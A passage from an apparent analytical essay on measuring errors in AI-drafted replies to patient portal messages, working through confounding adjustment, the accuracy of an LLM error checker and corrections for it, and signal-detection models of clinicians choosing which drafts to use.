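The simplest remedy is to compare used and discarded drafts within each type of message. In the scheduling example, both groups average 0.2 errors for scheduling messages and 0.8 for clinical ones, so the gap disappears.

The Mantel-Haenszel method combines such comparisons into one ratio. For each type of message, it multiplies the errors in used drafts by the share of drafts that clinicians discarded, and the errors in discarded drafts by the share they used. It then adds up each set of products and divides the total for used drafts by the total for discarded drafts. In the example:

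(18 × 0.70 + 16.8 × 0.97) / (42 × 0.30 + 543.2 × 0.03) = 28.9 / 28.9 = 1

A ratio of 1 means that there is no difference once message type is taken into account.

Now suppose the clinicians do catch some errors, so that used drafts average 0.15 errors for scheduling messages and 0.6 for clinical ones, while discarded drafts still average 0.2 and 0.8. The unadjusted rates are 0.24 for used drafts and 0.66 for discarded ones, so used drafts seem to have 64% fewer errors. The Mantel-Haenszel ratio is 0.75, which correctly shows that they have 25% fewer errors than discarded drafts of the same type. A gap as large as Stanford's could therefore come from a modest amount of error detection and a large difference in the kinds of message.

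Chen and colleagues could try this with their existing data, which include the prompt, department, specialty, date and recipient's name for each draft. The main obstacle is that few drafts were used. If the 132 used drafts and their 36 errors were spread evenly over 11 specialties, each specialty would have 12 drafts and about three errors. Broader categories would have more drafts each, but would again mix easy and hard messages. A "medications" category, for instance, could include both a routine refill and a question about a dangerous side effect. A single pooled ratio can also mislead if clinicians catch most errors in one type of message and hardly any in another.

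Comparing used and discarded drafts from the same clinician removes stable differences between clinicians, such as role, specialty and a general liking for drafts, but not the clinician's tendency to use drafts for easier messages. Clinicians who use every draft or none can't be included in this comparison, and there may be many. In the 2023 pilot, gastroenterology physicians and advanced practice clinicians used an average of only 1.1 drafts each.

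Regression can account for several factors at once. A simple model for the scheduling example would be:

log(expected errors per draft) = a + b × used + c × clinical

Here "used" is 1 for a used draft and 0 for a discarded one, and "clinical" is 1 for a clinical message and 0 for a scheduling one. For messages of the same type, *e* to the power of b is the error rate of used drafts divided by that of discarded drafts, which is 0.75 in the version where clinicians catch some errors. An analyst could add terms for the prompt, the specialty and the clinician, but with only 36 errors in used drafts, the estimates would become unstable after a few terms.

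Cao and colleagues used a regression that accounted for differences between individual messages and between clinicians. Every message had several drafts and several raters, so they could tell a hard message from a bad draft. In an ordinary inbox, each message has one draft and usually one person deciding whether to use it. The analyst then has to rely on recorded features, such as the message's category or length, and any difficulty these features miss remains in the comparison, a problem that randomised designs avoid.

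### What should stay out of the adjustment

Adjusting for more factors isn't always better, because some of them are part of how clinicians recognise a bad draft. For example, an analyst might ask another physician to rate whether each draft answers the patient's question, then compare used and discarded drafts with the same rating. If clinicians reject drafts mainly because they don't answer the question, this adjustment would remove most of the effect the analyst was trying to measure. The same applies to adjusting for a rating of how trustworthy the draft looks.

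Length and tone are harder to classify because they may influence a clinician for reasons unrelated to accuracy, but the Stanford list also counts short messages and lack of empathy as errors. Both codes are among the ten most common. The empathy code was 4 percentage points less common in used drafts than in discarded ones. By the list's definition, a clinician who rejects a cold draft has rejected a draft with an error, so adjusting for tone would hide a correct decision. An analyst interested only in clinical errors could exclude the style codes and report results with and without an adjustment for length.

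A comparison can reasonably adjust for what was settled before the model wrote the draft, such as the patient's message, the date, the prompt and who first received the message. Adjusting for who eventually replied is less suitable, because the draft can affect who that is. Nine of the 12 Colorado nurses said the drafts let them handle more messages without forwarding them. If a nurse forwards a message because its draft is poor, and the physician then discards the draft, adjusting for the physician's role would make the nurse's good judgement look like a difference between professions.

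## Does the error count treat both groups alike?

Adjusting for message type won't correct for a checker that counts errors differently in used and discarded drafts. If the checker caught most errors in discarded drafts but missed many in used ones, used drafts would seem more accurate than they are. The Stanford rates of 0.27 and 0.69 errors per draft therefore depend on how accurate the checker is and whether it is equally accurate in both groups.

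### How often the checker agrees with a physician

To test the checker, Chen and colleagues had a physician read 100 of the 1,570 drafts, along with the patients' messages and chart data, and label every error using the same list of codes. The physician found errors in 57 drafts, and the checker in 36.

| | Checker | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with at least one error | 36 | 57 |
| Total errors (calculated) | 134 | 102 |
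| Drafts with a clinical reasoning error | 36 | 54 |
| Drafts with a communication error | 32 | 16 |
| Drafts with a privacy error | 7 | 0 |

The checker flagged fewer drafts than the physician but counted more errors, because it averaged 3.7 errors per flagged draft and the physician averaged 1.8. Its error count per draft is therefore too high for many of the drafts it flags, and zero for many others that contain errors.

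The checker caught 59 of the 102 errors the physician found, a sensitivity of 0.58. It assigned 134 labels in total, 75 of which the physician had not assigned, so its precision, the share of its labels that were right, was 0.44. Without the past exchanges, sensitivity was 0.29 and precision 0.23. The checker's specificity of 0.98 is less impressive than it sounds, because it counts every code that both the checker and the physician left off a draft, and most codes don't apply to most drafts.

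The checker and the physician agreed exactly on the error codes for 50 of the 100 drafts, but in 36 to 43 of these neither had found an error, so they agreed completely on only 7 to 14 drafts with errors. These are ranges because Chen and colleagues don't report how many drafts both flagged. That number can't be more than 36, the number the checker flagged, and it must be at least 29. Across the error list's five domains, both found an error in the same domain of the same draft 47 times. At most 18 of these can be outside clinical reasoning, because the physician found only 16 drafts with communication errors and two with bias, so both must have found a clinical reasoning error in at least 29 drafts.

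The checker often missed violations of local workflow rules, such as who in a clinic handles a certain kind of request. Chen and colleagues point out that staff sometimes don't write these rules down. The checker also overused the code for ambiguous or conflicting instructions, applying it even to drafts whose instructions were straightforward.

The researchers chose equal numbers of flagged and unflagged drafts for the sample of 100, although the published counts show only 36 flagged by the version with past exchanges and 43 by the version without. Even 36% is well above the 20% that the checker flagged among all 1,570 drafts. Missed errors occur only in unflagged drafts, so a sample with too few unflagged drafts makes the checker look more sensitive than it is.

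We can estimate the size of this effect by treating the 100 drafts as random samples of the flagged and unflagged drafts. Among the 100, the checker flagged between 51% and 63% of the drafts in which the physician found an error. Weighting the 100 to match all 1,570 drafts lowers this to between 31% and 43%. About half of all drafts would then contain an error by the physician's standard, compared with the 20% that the checker flagged.

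Chen and colleagues don't report the checker's accuracy separately for used and discarded drafts. Clinicians used only 8.4% of the 1,570 drafts, so the physician probably read seven or eight used ones, too few to show whether the checker was less accurate on them.

### If the checker is equally accurate in both groups

Epidemiologists have long had to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The Rogan-Gladen correction, which they developed for this purpose, also works for an error checker. The share of drafts a checker flags is made up of real errors it catches and false alarms:

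flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Here sensitivity and specificity refer to whole drafts, not to individual codes. Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the checker flags 8% of used drafts and 21% of discarded ones, the shares estimated earlier by assuming that flagged drafts in both groups average the same number of errors. Suppose also that its sensitivity is 0.6 and its specificity 0.95 in both groups. These two values are only for illustration. The true shares would be:

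- Used drafts: (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.6 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.55, or about 5%
- Discarded drafts: (0.21 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.6 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.16 / 0.55, or about 29%

The correction widens the gap from 13 to 24 percentage points. If the checker is equally inaccurate in both groups, its mistakes make the groups look more alike than they are.

In this situation, sensitivity doesn't affect the ratio of the two true shares, because both have the same denominator, but specificity affects it a great deal. The ratio of used to discarded would be 0.38 with a specificity of 1 and 0.19 with a specificity of 0.95. With a specificity of 0.92, false alarms alone could account for all the flagged used drafts, and the estimated true share for used drafts would be zero. The Stanford validation, weighted as before, is compatible with any specificity from 0.92 to 1.

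The correction works only if the checker does better than random guessing, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes. It also requires the checker's sensitivity and specificity to be the same wherever an analyst applies them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction after GPT-5.4 labelled 65,704 pairs drawn from different reviews of scientific papers as similar or not. The paper measured the model's accuracy on 164 pairs and lists as a limitation that the correction assumes the same accuracy for the rest.

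### If it misses more in one group

The checker could easily be less sensitive to errors in used drafts than in discarded ones. If a clinician discards a draft because it has the wrong name, the checker can easily find that error too. Errors in used drafts didn't lead a clinician to discard them, and may also be harder for a language model to notice. The validation gives some support for this, since the checker found fewer clinical reasoning errors than the physician but twice as many drafts with communication errors. If the errors in used drafts are mostly clinical, the checker will miss more of them.

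In the illustration, lowering the sensitivity for used drafts from 0.6 to 0.2 raises the calculated true share with an error from 5% to 20%. The table shows how other differences in accuracy would change the result, starting from the same flagged shares of 8% and 21% in every row.

| Sensitivity (used / discarded) | Specificity (used / discarded) | True share, used | True share, discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
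| 0.6 / 0.6 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 5% | 29% |
| 0.2 / 0.6 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 20% | 29% |
| 0.15 / 0.6 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 30% | 29% |
| 0.6 / 0.6 | 0.95 / 0.82 | 5% | 7% |

In the third row, the gap disappears because the checker misses almost all the errors in used drafts. In the last row, it nearly disappears because the checker gives more false alarms for discarded drafts. This could happen if, for instance, discarded drafts were longer and the checker tended to mark long drafts as ambiguous.

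The rates of 0.27 and 0.69 errors per draft have the same weakness. If precision were the same in both groups and the checker caught 58% of the errors in discarded drafts, the true rates would be equal only if it caught 23% of those in used drafts. That difference is large, so unequal sensitivity probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but it could explain a good part of it, and confounding by message type could account for some of the rest.

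If a checker is more accurate on one group than the other, its errors can even reverse the comparison. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied language-model judges, models that grade other models' answers much as the Stanford checker grades drafts. On a set of biology questions, the model Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One judge's raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind, because the judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers. Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction with a single estimate of the judge's accuracy for both models put Gemma even further behind, by 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49).

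The error grew because the correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, called Youden's J. Dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the numerator. For used drafts with a sensitivity of 0.2 and a specificity of 0.95, J is 0.15. One more flagged draft among the 132 would raise the flagged share by 0.8 percentage points and the estimated true share by 5. Even if the hospital knew the checker's accuracy exactly, a 95% interval around the 20% estimate would run from zero to about 50%.

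### When the clinician's reply is the yardstick

Some methods score a draft by comparing it with the reply the clinician sent. This favours used drafts, because a reply based on the draft will usually resemble it.

Seegmiller and colleagues at Dartmouth developed EditJudge to estimate how much a clinician would edit a draft, and it shows how large the effect can be. It splits the clinician's reply into sentences, and a language model searches the draft for content that matches each one. A sentence without a match counts as an addition the clinician would have to make. The software then removes the matching content from the draft and counts the remaining sentences as deletions. In a test on 50 examples, the model correctly judged whether there was a match 96% of the time.

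Suppose the draft reply to Anna Reed has four sentences after the greeting. They express sympathy, explain that loose stools are common with amoxicillin, and tell her to take the tablets with food and to finish the course. One clinician keeps all four sentences and adds two, one about the flu shot and one about when to seek help. Four of the six sentences in the clinician's reply match the draft, so recall is 4/6. The clinician deleted nothing from the draft, so precision is 4/4. EditJudge calculates their harmonic mean, called F1, which is 0.80.

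Another clinician ignores the same draft and writes four sentences of his own. He says that loose stools are common, Anna should finish the tablets, she should call if the diarrhoea becomes severe, and she can come in on Friday. Only the first two match the draft, so recall and precision are both 2/4 and F1 is 0.50. The draft has the same faults in both cases but scores much higher when a clinician has used it.

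In real data the difference could be even larger. Seegmiller and colleagues had three clinicians reply to the same 40 messages, then scored each clinician's replies as if they were drafts for the others. The average F1 was 0.24, about the same as the best AI model's 0.26 on the full set of 100 messages. A competent reply from a colleague can therefore score 0.24, while a draft sent almost unchanged scores close to 1.

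Like the Dutch team's overlap scores, F1 doesn't measure how much a difference matters. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea who was taking a drug for acid reflux. The AI's draft suggested changes to her diet, but the physician asked whether she might be pregnant. EditJudge would count this difference as just one deletion and one addition.

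The Dartmouth study avoids the problem of replies that began as drafts. The university's article describes the portal as already using AI to draft replies, but according to Seegmiller and colleagues, the hospital was not an early adopter and the team could not use its models for live messages. Clinicians wrote the reference replies without seeing the drafts under test. A hospital that applied EditJudge to an inbox where clinicians do use drafts would need separate replies from people who hadn't seen the drafts.

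### What the Stanford checker may have seen

The Stanford checker may have received the reply that was sent to the patient, even though it isn't designed to compare drafts with sent replies. The five past exchanges it uses as examples come from an archive of all 146,681 triplets, including the 1,570 it was checking. Unless the researchers excluded it, each message's own exchange would come first among the five, because a message is most similar to itself, and that exchange includes the real reply.

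Chen and colleagues call the examples "historical", which could mean that the system retrieved only earlier messages, but they don't say that they excluded the reply actually sent to the same message. If they didn't, the examples given to the checker for a used draft would often have included an edited version of that draft, presented as an example of how Stanford's clinicians answer. For a discarded draft, they would have included a reply that someone had written without the draft. The checker could then have flagged more errors in discarded drafts just because they differed from the example. The researchers did not prompt the checker to compare the draft directly with the examples, which may have reduced the effect but would not necessarily have eliminated it.

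Excluding a message's own reply would still leave a smaller problem. Clinicians were already using AI drafts when the archived replies were written, so some of those replies began as drafts. Because the system looks for examples from the same physician, physicians who use many drafts will have more of these replies among their examples. The checker may then treat the AI's usual phrasing and omissions as those physicians' normal practice, and they also supply a large share of the used drafts.

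Chen and colleagues could test for both problems with results they already have. They also ran the checker without past exchanges, but they don't report how many of the errors it found that way were in used drafts. If used drafts still had about 60% fewer errors, the archive is unlikely to be the cause of the gap. A different result would be hard to interpret, because the checker is less accurate overall without past exchanges.

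Seegmiller and colleagues gave models past exchanges from an archive of 144,000 conversations to help them write drafts. They took all the test messages from a separate group of 2,000.

### Combining the checker with human labels

Physicians can't read every draft, but they can review a sample large enough to correct the checker's results. Prediction-powered inference starts with the share of drafts the checker flags and adds the average difference between the physicians' labels and the checker's in that sample.

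For example, suppose physicians review a random 100 of the 1,438 discarded drafts and find errors in 30%, while the checker flags 20% of the same 100. If the checker flags 21% of the remaining drafts, the corrected share is 21% + (30% − 20%) = 31%. (The numbers are invented.) The hospital would do the same for used drafts, with a separate sample. This method doesn't require an estimate of sensitivity or specificity, and the checker can make different mistakes in the two groups without biasing the comparison.

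A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the checker gets:

corrected share = human share + λ × (checker's share in unreviewed drafts − checker's share in reviewed drafts)

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. The method uses the λ that makes the estimate most precise, so a poor checker gets little weight.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), a separate team from the Stanford researchers, proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference gives more precise estimates than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. Their proof assumes that the reviewed cases are a random sample of the whole. Stanford's 100 drafts don't meet this assumption without weighting, because the researchers deliberately included extra flagged drafts.

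The Rogan-Gladen correction has an advantage over prediction-powered inference when the human labels come from a different set of drafts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) showed in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the correction stays accurate even if errors are more common in the reviewed sample than in the drafts under study, provided sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Prediction-powered inference can be biased in that situation. A hospital could use the checker's accuracy on discarded drafts, which are plentiful, to correct the figures for used drafts only if the checker were equally accurate in both groups, which is in doubt.

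Fiedler's results suggest that separate human labels for each group are worth the extra work. On the biology questions, PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, although it estimated the lead at 14.9 points instead of 4.8. The Rogan-Gladen correction with separate labels gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, which is too wide to be useful. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each group and the difference between them, with a confidence interval for the difference. A small difference doesn't prove equal accuracy. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero, but the correction with shared labels still showed a clear gap between two models that were almost equally accurate.

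With a checker like the one in the illustration, a hospital might do better to leave out the Rogan-Gladen correction. Lee, Zeng and colleagues derived a condition for when corrected automated labels give a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels alone. A checker with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.95 fails that condition whatever the true share of drafts with an error. PPI++ would still help a little. If physicians reviewed 100 of the 1,438 discarded drafts and the true share was 29%, the checker's labels would make those 100 reviews about as informative as 150. (Both results are calculations from the published formulas.) There are only 132 used drafts, so physicians could read them all.

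All these methods rely on the human labels being correct, so any bias in the labels biases the result. A reviewer who knows that a colleague chose a draft may be more forgiving of it. If used and discarded drafts had the same error rate, but the reviewer missed a quarter of the errors in used drafts and none in discarded ones, used drafts would appear to have 25% fewer errors. Chen and colleagues gave their physician reviewer all the available record data but don't say whether this included the sent reply, which could have revealed that a clinician had used the draft.

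Reviewers also disagree about what counts as an error, especially an error of omission. The three clinicians in the Dartmouth study made the same choice about including a backup plan, such as when to call or seek urgent care, for only 47% of the messages. In all of those cases, they left it out. Some clinicians told the researchers that such plans burden patients more than they help. So one reviewer might count the missing warning in Anna Reed's draft as an error, while another might have left it out too.

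## How well does choosing among drafts filter out errors?

An analyst can score clinicians' choices among drafts as a diagnostic test for errors, with a discarded draft as a positive result. This works even though a clinician who discards a draft may have no opinion about whether it is faulty. Sensitivity is the share of faulty drafts that clinicians discard, and specificity is the share of sound drafts that they use. Clinicians who discarded every draft would have 100% sensitivity and 0% specificity.

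### From the choice to the error rate

Bayes' rule connects these shares to the error rate of used drafts. Let *p* be the share of all drafts that contain an error, *f* the share of faulty drafts that clinicians use, and *s* the share of sound drafts that they use. Then:

share of used drafts with an error = p × f / (p × f + (1 − p) × s)

Suppose 200 of 1,000 drafts contain errors, and clinicians use 5% of those and 10% of the rest. They would use 10 drafts with errors and 80 without, so about 11% of used drafts would contain errors, compared with 20% of all drafts.

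The rule is simpler in odds, the number of faulty drafts divided by the number of sound ones:

odds among used drafts = odds among all drafts × f / s

Only the ratio of *f* to *s* matters here. If clinicians used 50% of the faulty drafts and all of the sound ones, the ratio would still be one half, and 11% of used drafts would still contain an error. But these clinicians would be far better at telling faulty drafts from sound ones, since every draft they discarded would be faulty, whereas 720 of the 910 discarded drafts in the first case were sound.

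### The Stanford figures as a test result

Stanford's clinicians look much more like the first case. The earlier estimate was that they used about 11 of the 307 drafts that Chen and colleagues' checker flagged, assuming equal numbers of errors per flagged draft in both groups. The rest of the table follows from the published totals.

| | Flagged drafts | Unflagged drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Used | 11 | 121 |
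| Discarded | 296 | 1,142 |
| Share discarded | 96% | 90% |

The clinicians discarded 96% of the 307 flagged drafts, but they also discarded 90% of the drafts in which the checker found nothing. If they had picked 132 drafts at random, about 26 would have been flagged. They used 11 flagged drafts, so their choices kept about 15 more out of use than random selection would have, or 5% of the 307. Most of the other flagged drafts would have gone unused anyway.

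Discarded drafts were flagged only slightly more often than drafts overall (21% against 20%), while used drafts were flagged much less often (8%). Clinicians discarded nearly all the drafts, so the rate for discarded drafts had to be close to the overall rate, and only the rate for the small used group could differ much from it.

The same relative gap would mean more at a hospital with higher adoption. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues found that Dutch physicians started from 58% of drafts. If 20% of those drafts had been flagged and the flagged share had been 0.40 times as high among used drafts as among discarded ones, the physicians would have discarded about 64% of flagged drafts and 36% of unflagged ones. (This is a calculation. The Dutch team did not count errors this way.)

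The Stanford table counts the checker's flags as if they were real errors. It also shows only an association, which differences in message type could produce even if the people choosing drafts detected no errors.

### Skill and willingness

Signal detection theory separates how well people tell two things apart (sensitivity) from how readily they give one answer (response bias). Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using it to study people who check AI output. This section uses the terms "skill" and "threshold" instead, because "sensitivity" already has another meaning here.

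In the simplest version, each draft gives the clinician some level of suspicion. Suspicion follows a bell curve for sound drafts and an identical curve, shifted upwards, for faulty ones. The clinician discards any draft above her threshold. Skill is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations, written d′:

d′ = z(share of faulty drafts discarded) − z(share of sound drafts discarded)

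Here *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For Stanford, d′ is 1.80 − 1.31, or about 0.5. A clinician with this d′ who compared one flagged and one unflagged draft would find the flagged one more suspicious about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

That estimate is fragile. If 26 of the used drafts were flagged instead of 11, d′ would be zero, and if only 6 were flagged, it would be about 0.8. Correcting the checker's labels with the earlier illustrative sensitivity of 0.6 and specificity of 0.95 would raise the original estimate to about 0.9.

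Unread drafts also make clinicians' judgement look worse than it is. If clinicians read only a fifth of the drafts, regardless of quality, they would have read about 61 flagged drafts and used 11, and read about 253 unflagged drafts and used 121. They would therefore have discarded 82% of the flagged drafts they read and 52% of the unflagged ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.9. So the filter could be weak because clinicians judge drafts poorly or because they seldom read them.

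The next table shows how changing only the threshold affects the results. All its figures are calculated on the assumption that clinicians read every draft, that 20% of drafts are faulty and that d′ is always 0.5. A borderline draft is exactly at the threshold, so the clinician could equally well use or discard it.

| Adoption rate | Used drafts with an error | Borderline drafts with an error | Discarded drafts with an error | Faulty drafts used per 1,000 drafts |
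|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 8% | 10% | 21% | 7 |
| 20% | 10% | 13% | 22% | 21 |
| 50% | 14% | 19% | 26% | 69 |
| 80% | 17% | 26% | 32% | 135 |

Two clinicians can be equally good at recognising a faulty draft and still have different error rates in the drafts they use. For example, if one uses 20% of her drafts and the other uses 50%, an error might appear in 10% of the first clinician's used drafts and 14% of the second's, which makes the first seem more careful.

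A clinician does best to discard any draft whose chance of an error is above the threshold K / (K + L), where *K* is the loss from discarding a sound draft and *L* is the loss from using a faulty one. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives an equivalent rule for people checking AI-assisted work, and defines over-reliance as using a threshold too lenient for the stakes.

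Suppose using a faulty draft is nine times as bad as discarding a sound one. A clinician should then use a draft only if its chance of containing an error is below 10%. With a d′ of 0.5, she should use about 7% of her drafts, close to Stanford's 8.4%. With a d′ of 1.5, she should use about 49%, and only 4% of those would contain an error. So a clinician who doesn't dislike AI and isn't unusually strict may still sensibly use few drafts because she can't tell which are safe.

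In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, the economists Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) found a similar pattern among radiologists diagnosing pneumonia. They estimated that differences in skill could explain 39% of the variation in diagnostic decisions. Radiologists in their model regard a missed case as worse than a false alarm, so the less skilled ones diagnose pneumonia more readily. In a much smaller study, *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound*, two of six examiners were both worse at telling malignant from benign salivary gland tumours and readier to call a tumour malignant.

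Chan, Gentzkow and Yu could compare radiologists because patients were assigned to them almost at random. Portal messages usually go to the patient's own care team, so two clinicians who use drafts at different rates may also have received different kinds of messages.

### The average draft and the borderline draft

A hospital considering whether to encourage clinicians to use more drafts needs to know how often the additional drafts would contain errors. The error rate among all used drafts is a poor guide to this, because it includes the drafts that were easy to accept. In the table's 50% row, 14% of used drafts contain an error, compared with 19% of borderline drafts, which are the ones clinicians would use next.

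The gap between average and borderline cases has also caused problems in research on discrimination, where it is called infra-marginality. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example in which white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers either a 1% or a 50% chance. Police officers apply the same standard to both groups, searching anyone whose chance is at least 10%. Yet 75% of searches of white drivers find contraband, compared with 50% of searches of black drivers, which makes it look as if officers apply a lower standard when searching black drivers.

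*Assessing racial inequality in COVID-19 testing with Bayesian threshold tests* (2020) applies the same reasoning to medicine. The share of tests that come back positive is an average over everyone tested, so it can differ from the probability of infection at which doctors decide to test.

With drafts, suppose two clinicians both accept any draft with less than a 15% chance of an error. One receives drafts with a chance of either 1% or 40%, and the other receives drafts with a chance of either 12% or 40%. Errors will appear in 1% of the first clinician's used drafts and 12% of the second's. A manager comparing these rates might tell the second clinician to be stricter, although both apply the same standard. (The numbers are invented.)

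Knowing the adoption rates as well doesn't solve the problem. Simoiu and colleagues constructed two situations with the same police search rates and success rates, but the group facing the lower threshold in one faced the higher threshold in the other. They therefore estimated thresholds and the spread of risk together, which requires assumptions about the shape of that spread. They applied this method to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina, whereas a study with only 132 used drafts could not support separate estimates for many clinicians.

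### Discarded drafts can still be checked

Drafts are much easier to study than bail or loans in one respect, because a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases them. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* and proposed a method called contraction, which uses differences between lenient and strict decision-makers. The analyst starts with the cases a lenient judge released, removes those an algorithm rates riskiest until the release rate matches a stricter judge's, and then compares the two groups' failure rates.

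D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the same problem when evaluating a system for small loans. The repayment record showed who was right when a loan officer had approved a loan that the system would have refused, but there was no such record when the officer had refused a loan that the system would have approved.

Discarded drafts stay in the record, so a physician can read them and count the errors. This allowed the Stanford team to examine 1,438 discarded drafts, and it allows a hospital to estimate both *f* and *s*. By contrast, a lender can calculate the default rate among approved loans, but not how many good borrowers it turned away.

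Reading a discarded draft doesn't reveal, though, whether the clinician would have corrected its errors if she had used it, or whether a patient would have been harmed. A randomised trial can answer some such questions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and Greiner, 2024) describes one that randomly determined whether judges saw an algorithm's risk assessment. The trial found that the recommendations did not make the judges' decisions about cash bail more accurate.

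### What happens if clinicians use more drafts

The effect of higher adoption depends on what causes it. If clinicians read twice as many drafts and judge them just as carefully, *f* and *s* both double and their ratio stays the same. At Stanford, about 8% of used drafts would still be flagged, but the number of flagged drafts used would rise from about 7 to 14 per 1,000.

Clinicians who instead become less demanding correspond to lower rows of the table. Going from 50% to 80% adoption adds 300 used drafts per 1,000, of which about 66 (22%) are faulty. That is a higher share than among all drafts, so an adoption target could lead clinicians to use drafts that are worse than average. The ratio of used to discarded error rates would not reveal this, because it is about 0.52 in both rows.

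An experiment suggests that such a shift can happen without anyone deciding on it. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. These participants were no better than people working alone at telling whether a theme was present, but they needed less evidence to say that it was, with thresholds 0.19 to 0.34 standard deviations lower. The threshold fell further during the experiment for those who received only a recommendation or a recommendation with an explanation. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling whether a theme was present, but their knowledge had no effect on their thresholds.

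Word puzzles differ greatly from patient care, and accepting a draft is a different decision from spotting a theme. To illustrate the scale, if willingness to use drafts rose by 0.3 from the table's first row, adoption would rise from 8% to 14% and the number of faulty drafts in use from 7 to 13 per 1,000.

Better prose could have a similar effect. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* reports higher use after prompt changes, but that increase doesn't show whether the drafts became more accurate or only more appealing. If smoother writing makes sound and faulty drafts seem less suspicious to the same degree, it has the same effect as lowering the threshold for using a draft. If it also makes them harder to tell apart, reducing d′ from 0.5 to 0.2, the share of used drafts with an error at 50% adoption rises from 14% to 17%. At 100% adoption,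 the error rate among used drafts equals the rate among all drafts, however skilled the clinicians are.

Improvements in accuracy can only partly offset this. Suppose a new model halves the share of faulty drafts to 10%, and adoption rises from 8% to 50% with d′ still at 0.5. About 7% of used drafts would contain an error, a slightly smaller share than before. But clinicians would start from about 33 faulty drafts per 1,000 generated instead of 7, so they would have more errors to correct.

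Whether this is worse for patients depends on what the clinicians would have written themselves. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models people taking advice from AI and finds that accepting advice more readily improves accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can reduce it when the person is more accurate. Chen and colleagues counted errors only in the drafts, not in replies that clinicians wrote from scratch, so their data can't show whether higher adoption would increase or reduce the errors in the replies patients receive.

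## Do clinicians correct the errors in the drafts they use?

A clinician can keep a draft's errors from reaching the patient by discarding the draft or by correcting it before sending it. Chen and colleagues' comparison at Stanford covers only discarding. They counted the errors in each draft as the model wrote it, so clinicians may have corrected anywhere from none to all of the 36 errors in the used drafts.

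If Anna Reed's clinician starts from the draft, changes "Angela" to "Anna" and adds a line about the flu shot, she fixes two of the three errors, but Anna still gets no advice on when to seek help. The Stanford count for this draft would remain three.

### An experiment with planted errors

The most direct evidence on correction comes from Biro and colleagues (2025), who planted errors in AI drafts and checked whether physicians removed them. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the design. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area each worked through 18 simulated portal messages, all with an AI draft. Four of the drafts were faulty, and Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists what was wrong with them:

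- a typo in the name of a medication
- outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination
- no recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, mistaken for a stomach bug

Between 13 and 15 physicians failed to deal adequately with each of the four errors in the AI drafts, according to epocrates. Medical Economics reports that 35% to 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited, and that only one corrected all four.

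That last result sounds the most alarming, but it adds little to the others. Even if physicians had an even chance of catching each error, only about one in 16 would catch all four. The more useful figure is the average, and on average the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. It is also imprecise. For an error that 13 of 20 physicians missed, a 95% interval for the miss rate runs from about 43% to 82%. (This is a calculation that treats the physicians as a random sample.)

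The results show little sign that physicians caught the typo more easily than the missing emergency advice, although a surface error should be easier to catch. Fifteen of the 20 physicians missed the ketoacidosis error, and the published average implies that about 13 missed each of the other errors, including the typo. A difference of two physicians could easily be chance.

Many physicians edited a faulty draft and still left the error in it. If 35% to 45% of the 20 physicians sent a draft untouched, then 11 to 13 changed something, but only five to seven fixed the error. Calculated from the published ranges, between 38% and 64% of the physicians who edited a faulty draft removed the error. A hospital that counted every edited draft as corrected would greatly overestimate the number of corrections in this case.

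In a survey after the task, 18 of the 20 physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, and 15 believed the drafts were safe to use. Since 19 of the 20 had sent at least one reply containing an error, at least 14 of those 15 had done so.

### Could the physicians discard a draft?

Medical Economics describes the task as reviewing and editing the drafts. Neither it nor PcMED Project mentions an option to start with a blank reply, which clinicians have in a real inbox. If the physicians didn't have that option, they may have edited drafts they would otherwise have discarded, which would make the result much less applicable to used drafts.

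To see why, take 20 physicians who all receive the same faulty draft. Fourteen don't notice the error and six do. If everyone must work from the draft and those who notice the error fix it, 14 of the 20 used drafts go out with the error, or 70%. Now let them discard the draft, and assume that half of the 14 do so for some other reason, such as its length. There are two extreme cases (all the numbers are invented):

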